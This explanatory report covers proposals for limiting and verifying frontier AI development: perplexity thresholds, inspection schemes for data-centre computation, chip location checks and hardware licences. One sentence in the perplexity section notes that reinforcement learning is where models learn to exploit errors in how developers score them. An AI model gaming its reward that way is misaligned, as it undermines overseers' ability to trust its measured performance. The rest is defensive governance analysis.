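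Training compute is therefore useful as a first filter. A model with very high training compute probably deserves attention, and a regulator can identify such a model before it is trained. Low training compute is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless, and that evidence will weaken further if developers continue to move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and to running the model.

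### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that reflects the quality of training as well as its quantity. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

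To measure it, researchers give a model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If there are n tokens and the model gave the i-th one probability pᵢ, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score L = 0. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, taking the geometric mean over all tokens.

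OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

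Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it falls when a developer uses a better algorithm to train a better predictor with the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR researcher, speaking for himself, who called perplexity a step in the right direction for this reason.

However, scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the score even if the model understands the text equally well. When Meta moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the average token in a sample of English grew from 3.17 characters to 3.94. A change of that size alone would raise a log-perplexity of 0.80 to 0.99. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between its recent models and GPT-3.5. Developers could avoid this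 problem by measuring the score per character, but they would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. A company whose training data resembled that text would have an advantage.

According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges the problem of comparison and also that perplexity misses progress made after pre-training. The second problem is serious. thezvi points out that in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models became far more capable, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a score slightly better than GPT-4's, the limit would hardly have affected that progress, but it would have applied to later models, because scores improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

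Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He released Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question, but objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. This last objection matters most for safety. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without changing their perplexity. Reinforcement learning is also the stage at which models learn to exploit errors in how developers score them, so the limit could shift effort towards training in which models are harder to keep aligned.

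Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He says developers might, for example, have to create a successor to today's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning before going further. The pace of development would then depend on progress in alignment research. He has not said who would check that a company had met the condition or that its score was genuine. An outsider can estimate compute from a data centre's chips and electricity, but checking a perplexity score requires running the unreleased model.

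## How an inspector could check what a data centre has run

Two rival states might one day agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to release any model before testing it. If one state then declared that a data centre had done only permitted work last month, the other would want to check. But an inspector who could freely read the weights and code on the chips could also steal them, so the owner has to convince the inspector without revealing them.

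States have not yet agreed on limits of this kind. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with executives from ten companies, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The United States and China are not among the signatories. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, public access to non-sensitive results and better reporting of serious incidents. But the Call sets no common risk limits, so an inspector would have nothing in it to check a data centre against. The French presidency's announcement also included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

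Researchers work on verification because states may refuse limits that they can't check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state that held back alone could put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Arms control gives this argument some support. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of deals that states would consider and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

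### Saving traces of a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a scheme for checking whether large training runs follow rules. The rules could limit a run's total compute, the data it uses or the finished model's score on a test.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause training at random moments, copy those weights to the owner's storage and calculate a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file. The chip would keep the hash for the inspector, while the weights would stay with the owner. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights just before each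 snapshot.

The owner also keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints of the whole model. At first the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.

Next, the inspector chooses chips at random and visits them, or has them brought to a neutral site, then confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering. This works only if the inspector has a reliable list of all the chips a state owns, and finding undeclared sites is a separate problem.

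For every hash, the owner must then supply a transcript that accounts for it. A snapshot contains millions of numbers or more, so two different training runs are very unlikely to produce the same one by accident. The two sides check the transcript on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both accept, with no outside connection. The owner loads the transcript itself there, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes supplied earlier.

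The cluster then reruns a few short segments of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data and obtains a set of weights W′. If the owner's next checkpoint is W, the segment passes when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side measures the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. Rerunning segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. Once the transcript passes, the cluster can check whether the training followed the rules. It could also run the finished model to let an inspector confirm a test score or a perplexity figure without taking the weights away.

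### How many chips to inspect

The arithmetic for random inspections is the same as for clean test runs of a model. If a fraction p of the chips hold evidence of a violation, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips hold evidence and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one that does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000, provided that 1% of them hold evidence.

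However, p is smaller than the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run, because some of those chips may not have saved a snapshot in time. Shavit's example assumes that each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average. Over 30 days, the chance that a chip saves at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. If a state with 100,000 chips secretly trained on 1,000 of them for a month, about 0.95% of its chips would hold evidence, and 300 checks would have about a 94% chance of finding some. Spreading the run over more months on fewer chips would help the state very little, because the inspector draws a new sample every month.

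Inspectors may miss a run that is not far over the legal limit. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the limit, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs at least twice the permitted size.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that it would take roughly 232,000 chip checks a year to catch any run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days with 90% probability. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of chips, and ten million may now be too low. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped almost four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

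### Forged histories

The transcript is the weakest part of the scheme, because an owner might invent a second history that leads to the same snapshot but leaves out the forbidden data. For example, the owner could claim that the snapshot showed the model's random starting weights and that training had not begun. To prevent this, Shavit would require owners to generate all starting weights from a known formula and a short number, so that an inspector can check them.

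An owner could also commit in advance to its training data and settings by having the chip record a hash of them before training begins. The owner doesn't yet know what the weights will be at a later snapshot, so it can't prepare a false history to fit them. This method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training. That is a serious limitation now that developers use so much reinforcement learning.

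The method of rerunning segments comes from earlier research on proof of learning, which lets developers show that they trained a model themselves. Other researchers have since found forgeries that pass the original test. Shavit's problem is harder because a cheating state knows the true history and might use more compute on the forgery than on the training. He left finding a secure and efficient method as an open problem. Until someone finds one, a transcript that passes is good evidence against careless cheating but much weaker evidence against cheating by a determined state. Inspectors could still deter some cheating by keeping part of their tests secret, since the owner has to commit to a transcript before knowing how they will examine it.

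### Attestation and what both sides must trust

Even a perfect transcript test would be useless if the owner could alter the firmware that saves the snapshots. To address this, Shavit proposes attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity or the code it is running, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Many chips also have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software.

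A trusted execution environment keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could use one. They agree on a test program and read its code. The owner then supplies encrypted weights, and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions. The hardware lets only the agreed program read this data, then runs the program and signs the result. The inspector might learn only that the model passed, and the owner would not see the questions.

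Chips could also sign certificates for everyday work, such as a certificate that a model came from particular code and data. Developers have already released a limited open-source version. It is harder to stop an owner from deleting an inconvenient certificate, or from disguising a model's weights so that the firmware doesn't recognise them.

The inspector has to trust that nobody has extracted the secret key and that the approved software reports accurately. The owner has to trust that the chip has no hidden channel that could leak its data, and that the agreed program reveals no more than it should. Both therefore have to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. This would be hard for the United States and China, since each would have to rely partly on chips from the other's suppliers or allies. They can't settle the matter by examining the chips, because checking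 the full structure of an advanced chip would destroy it, as Harack and colleagues point out.

The security record of these features is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, so in his scheme inspectors look for tampering in person. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' figures. Attestation may be enough to deter a company that fears its own government, but it is a much less convincing safeguard against a government with skilled hackers and its own data centres.

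### Reproducing a model's outputs exactly

Shavit's test needs the tolerance ε because rounding can make two runs of the same computation on AI chips give slightly different results. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips add huge numbers of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the set-up.

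If the inspector tolerates small differences, a dishonest owner could hide a message in them, or change the software slightly to make room for undeclared work, and blame the mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the prize-winning paper from the ICML workshop, shows that most of these apparently random differences disappear when the inspector knows enough about the set-up.

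Cankaya ran widely used inference software on several kinds of NVIDIA chip, without any special settings to make the results repeatable. Identical conditions gave identical results, down to the last bit. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order different parts of the chip happened to finish. To reproduce a result elsewhere, an inspector needs a record of:

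- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- the way the owner divided the work between chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, or how many requests the chip processed together, at each step.

Only the batch size changes while a model runs, and recording it takes one extra whole number per step.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors. In a test on the attention part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. An inspector could therefore check a rival's results without buying or trusting the rival's chips. Imitation is very slow, with an overhead of around 10,000 times according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. But the inspector needs to check only a random sample, and the sampling formula for chips also applies to records of work. Cankaya estimates that tens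 to hundreds of processors running continuously would be enough, however much work the data centre does.

These results cover inference only. Training uses additional operations whose order can vary, although developers can choose repeatable versions of them. The imitation program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

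An inspector can also use the recorded batch size to detect undeclared requests that an owner has added to a batch of declared ones, since a different batch size often changes the rounding. However, batch size no longer affected the results when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so this check would have missed extra requests in those cases.

### Telling training from other work

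An exact match shows that the owner did the declared work. It gives little evidence of what other chips were doing, or what the same chips did at other times. Shavit had no reliable way for firmware to distinguish training from an unrelated job such as climate modelling, so he expected to exempt some chips from monitoring.

Training leaves physical signs. It takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model, so it uses roughly three times as much energy on the same text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether software can recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power use, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second, as the paper does, doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals nothing about the model or data.

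Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, including training, inference, and other jobs such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their detector distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they also disguised training as other work and retrained the detector on the disguises. It detected an average of 95.2% of disguises of types it had not seen, excluding cases in which the evader had studied its inner workings. In those cases, it detected between 43% and 87%.

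Even with the detector's 98.2% accuracy, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. Across the whole data set, the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Suppose that 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are secretly training. At the paper's average rates, the detector would correctly flag about 990 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 other chips, so three out of four alarms would be false. An inspector can adjust the detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more training. The readings are therefore better for deciding which chips to examine than for proving a violation.

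The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, whereas developers train leading models on many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari found training across several GPUs easier to detect than training on one, but they did not test a full cluster. Their ordinary training runs also did not include reinforcement learning, in which chips can spend most of their time generating attempts at tasks and would look much like chips running a finished model.

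The results also depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers can collect the readings itself because it controls the machines. But a state that owns the machines could send an inspector false readings. To prevent this, the chip would have to protect the readings, sign them and prove that the monitoring software was unaltered, which raises the problems of attestation again.

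### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), describes a method that doesn't rely on the AI chips. All data entering or leaving a site would have to pass through a gateway, which calculates hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to the inspector. Months later, the inspector can pick some hashes and ask for the original data. The owner loads it into a trusted cluster, which confirms that it matches the hashes and reruns the declared work that supposedly produced it.

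Neither side would trust a gateway that the other had built, so the design lets each check the other's equipment using passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre without any software. The splitters give the owner a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes.

The gateway also has to block hidden messages. Network traffic contains fields that senders can fill largely as they like, and the gaps between packets can also carry a code. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Either side could hide a message in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

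The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the inspector has to tolerate small rounding differences when rerunning the work, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reproduction could prevent most of this leakage, so the two papers complement each other.

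The design makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the site, though short results may still get through. It does not stop the owner from doing the work. The design also assumes that guards or sensors would detect any other link to the outside, such as a hidden radio. As of June 2026, the researchers had not validated the complete set-up. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They say existing network equipment already does similar work at that speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

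### Two plans for combining the tools

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four questions:

- Did the owner really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do anything undeclared?
- Are there hidden data centres?

A cheating state will exploit whichever of the four questions the inspector is worst at answering, so answering three of them well helps little if the fourth is easy to evade.

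The plan has six layers, and an inspector could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions. One uses security features in the AI chips. Another uses network taps, which record data passing between chips. A third uses sensors that measure things like power, so that the inspector can compare the total work done with the total declared. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

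Harack and colleagues focus on two ways to record what the chips have done. One uses existing trusted execution environments, and the other uses new network equipment that records from outside, much as in the gateway design. Both need a neutral data centre, which the rivals would build and guard together, to examine the records without exposing them. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including training spread over many small sites and military uses that states want to keep secret.

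The two plans differ most on the chips available today. Harack and colleagues think rollout could be rapid because some leading chips already have the necessary features, although they want more research on whether these can withstand very sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Given the record of vulnerabilities, their caution seems right for an agreement between major powers. Both groups favour using separate devices to avoid this problem, because these can be simpler than an AI chip and both parties to an agreement can inspect them.

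Harack and colleagues think that such devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Building new features into AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Overall, they judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner.

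The estimate of several months looks optimistic for anything beyond a first version. Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one device per server rack would be much cheaper, but more undeclared work could go undetected. The most thorough taps would also require changes to networking hardware that manufacturers treat as proprietary or package together with the chips. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain about the cost and time of using network devices at scale.

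Staff could start providing evidence before any of this equipment is ready. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would be hard to hide from everyone who might report it. ABC Color reports that the governments that signed the Paris Call plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which makes evidence from staff the layer closest to official adoption. But a state can restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and that becomes easier as AI takes over more of the research. Harack and colleagues would use staff as a parallel source of evidence, not as the main support for an agreement.

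### What researchers have demonstrated

| Part | Demonstrated | Still a plan or an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and training transcripts | Rerunning segments of training in research on proof of learning | A test that a state can't fool with a forged history |
| Attestation and trusted execution environments | Features in some AI chips on sale; a pilot of confidential safety tests by the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined | Resistance to an owner with physical access and a state's resources |
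| Exact reproduction of outputs | Inference on several types of NVIDIA chip | Training, and imitation of mixture-of-experts models |
| Recognising training | Tests on machines with up to eight GPUs | Full clusters, and readings that an owner can't forge |
| Fingerprints of all traffic | Similar components in other networks; a slow simulation | The complete gateway, and proof that no other link exists |
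| Trusted cluster or neutral data centre | Ordinary secure data centres | A site that two rival states both accept |

The parts demonstrated so far mostly concern work the owner has declared, especially inference. An agreement to limit training would rely more on the parts that are still plans or open problems.

None of these demonstrations tested the whole chain, from the chip to the inspector's verdict, against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best attackers try to break the results, and only then manufacturing at scale. Funders have so far paid for little of this. The grants that Baker and colleagues list for work on hardware mechanisms totalled $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected from a programme announced in 2025. The five years in Harack and colleagues' estimate begin only once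 governments make a serious effort.

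## How chips can be located and limited

Shavit's inspectors would pick chips at random from a list of every chip a state owns, but nobody has published a complete list, and owners can move chips after buying them. The United States also has a more immediate reason to track chips, because smugglers are getting around its ban on selling the most advanced ones to China. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reaching China in three months.

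### Measuring distance by signal delay

A regulator can't rely on a chip to report its own position, because GPS signals often fail to get through data centre walls and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends timing a signal instead. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the landmark records how long the exchange took.

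Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that time going each way, so the chip's distance d from the landmark is

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

A reply within 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 400 km away. If a company declares that a chip is in Singapore but has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would need more than 17 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip can appear further away than it is but never closer. The signature stops another machine near the landmark from answering in the chip's place, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

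A slow reply is harder to interpret, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and congestion adds further delay. In one of IAPS's examples, data from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. If the regulator assumes that data travels at the full speed of light, to be certain that nobody can beat the limit, an honest chip has to reply even faster to prove that it is nearby. IAPS tried this with real response times and estimated that honest chips might fail in more than half of cases. The regulator can instead allow for the usual delays on each route, but then an owner with a private, uncongested fibre could make a chip reply faster than expected and appear closer than it is.

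Export controls only require evidence that a chip is outside certain countries, not its precise position. This is fairly easy to establish for a chip in the middle of a large permitted country but difficult for one near a border. The Russian territory of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need to receive the chip's reply in under 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

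### What a location check leaves open

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler could also keep stolen chips offline permanently. The regulator would then know that the chips were missing, but not where they were. It could still investigate the buyer and use the number of missing chips to estimate roughly how much hidden computing power could exist.

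A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Regulators would need other evidence to enforce it, such as checks on customers' identities. A delay check also does not show what the chip is computing.

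IAPS suggests using delay checks as a first filter and following up on anything suspicious with a video tour or a visit. A video tour is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could stage it or generate it with AI.

### NVIDIA's tool and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs an open-source program that collects data from its servers, such as temperature, power use and location, and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The program can't switch chips off or change how they work. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers were free to ignore it.

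NVIDIA began requiring some customers to use the tool in November 2026, amid a scandal over its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Cloud companies in South-East Asia first had to enrol if they wanted to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They will have to show the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls, which chips they have and where. NVIDIA also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

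Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. But Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the company has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it applies to, or what happens to a customer that refuses. Nvidia has also not explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location in an audit. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with the H100's generation and the two after it, but cryptographically confirms a chip's identity only for the two newer ones. A dishonest owner of H100s may therefore find it easier to supply false data. Nvidia also decides who must install the tool, even though it profits from selling the chips.

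The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal duty. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force companies to build in tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

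*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June, would add the Act to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A delay check would qualify, as would regular on-site audits or statements from a US-based company that it still controls the chips. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and could require reports of chips that fail a check or show signs of tampering. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

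Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers involved to approve including the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

If it does, much will depend on which mechanisms the Commerce Department accepts. An owner could move chips the day after an annual audit, but a landmark server can repeat its delay check at any time. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's assessment that delay checks are the hardest of the permitted options to evade. CSET concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

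### Cost, surveillance and back doors

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. The company now requires some customers to use a tool that locates chips, which makes it hard to argue that locating them is impossible. However, the number of chips the tool covers doesn't show how well it would work if a customer tried to fool it.

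Estimates of the cost differ, but all are small for this industry. IAPS's 2024 report expected a system of delay checks to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A larger IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. The upper amount would buy about 420 H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues' figures imply. The government's own costs would be $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

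Lost sales could cost the industry far more. Foreign customers who suspect that American chips are used to spy on them may buy from Huawei or another competitor instead. ITI, an industry group, made a version of this argument in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It particularly objected to a draft that mentioned "workload verification methods", because customers might have to tell the US government what they were running.

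Supporters can reply that a delay check reveals only a chip's identity and its approximate distance from a server. The June text doesn't mention workloads, and it lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. But the department would have to consider stronger mechanisms in later years and could make them compulsory. Customers therefore have some reason to doubt the rules will stay so narrow.

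AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics have also compared location checks to the Clipper Chip. The US government promoted that encryption chip in the 1990s, and it had a built-in way for officials to read people's messages. The comparison is poor because timing a signed reply gives nobody a way to read an AI chip's data or control it.

However, supporters overstate what the Act rules out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text provides only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require them, which is weaker than a ban. Officials who used the Act to locate a chip in China would still have no way to switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to operate.

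### Licences that expire

A chip with a built-in licence check slows down or stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission to run. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of hardware controls describes the main proposals and gives the most detail on a design by the security researcher James Petrie. In this design, the chip generates a random number, and the regulator returns a signed licence for that number with an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then deducts from the allowance as it works. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence. At the speed Meta achieved when training Llama, an H100 would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days.

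Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential circuit, so that an owner couldn't remove the check by disabling one part. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. RAND, a research organisation, has described a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its speed when its licence expires. Intel's "On Demand" product, which restricts some of a processor's features in a similar way, shows that a company can sell hardware on these terms.

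A regulator could also refuse to renew the licence of any chip whose location can't be verified. False alarms from delay checks would then do much more damage. An inspector can follow up a failed check by asking for a video tour, but an automatic lock might shut down a data centre whose owner has done nothing wrong.

The back-door objection is much stronger for licences than for location checks, because a licence is meant to let an outsider stop the chip. Whoever signs the licences could disable another country's AI industry in a dispute, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. One answer is to require signatures from a majority of a group of governments. Nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement, such as what would happen if a government failed to respond.

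### Limits on links between chips

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a finished model can run on far fewer. Slower links between chips could therefore prevent large training runs while leaving the chips useful for running models. Ansari describes a proposal in which chips would communicate at full speed only within a group authorised in advance, and at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it.

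Training Llama 3.1 405B, for example, requires adjusting its 405 billion weights a great many times. At two bytes per weight, each set of adjustments comes to 810 gigabytes, which a single link at the proposed limit would take 13.5 minutes to carry.

Developers can reduce the delay by dividing the data among many links and exchanging it less often. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth of Llama's size, across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The methods are improving quickly. Ansari found no analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without severely restricting scientific computing, so a government that set a limit today would have to guess.

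### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A link limit enforces one rule, which the manufacturer must choose when designing the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose a more general device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through it. This "guarantee processor" could count operations, keep hashes of the training data and enforce licences. It could also show that the chip had not carried out a forbidden operation, by accounting for all the chip's work. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

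Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that rivals can examine its logic. Each side would still have to trust the factory that makes the processor. Routing all data through a second processor could slow the work down, and Ansari found no published research on how much. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules. They say strong physical protection could take several years.

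### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari's taxonomy contains 20 mechanisms: seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each one using published evidence and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. The table gives some examples. A few mechanisms have more than one rating because some versions are easier to build than others.

| Rating | Examples |
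|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough monitoring of electricity use; on-site inspections; export controls |
| Near-term (needs engineering but no basic research) | Location checks by signal delay; a registry of chips; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of training; off-switches in hardware; FlexHEG |
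| Speculative | Link limits built into chips; training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically |

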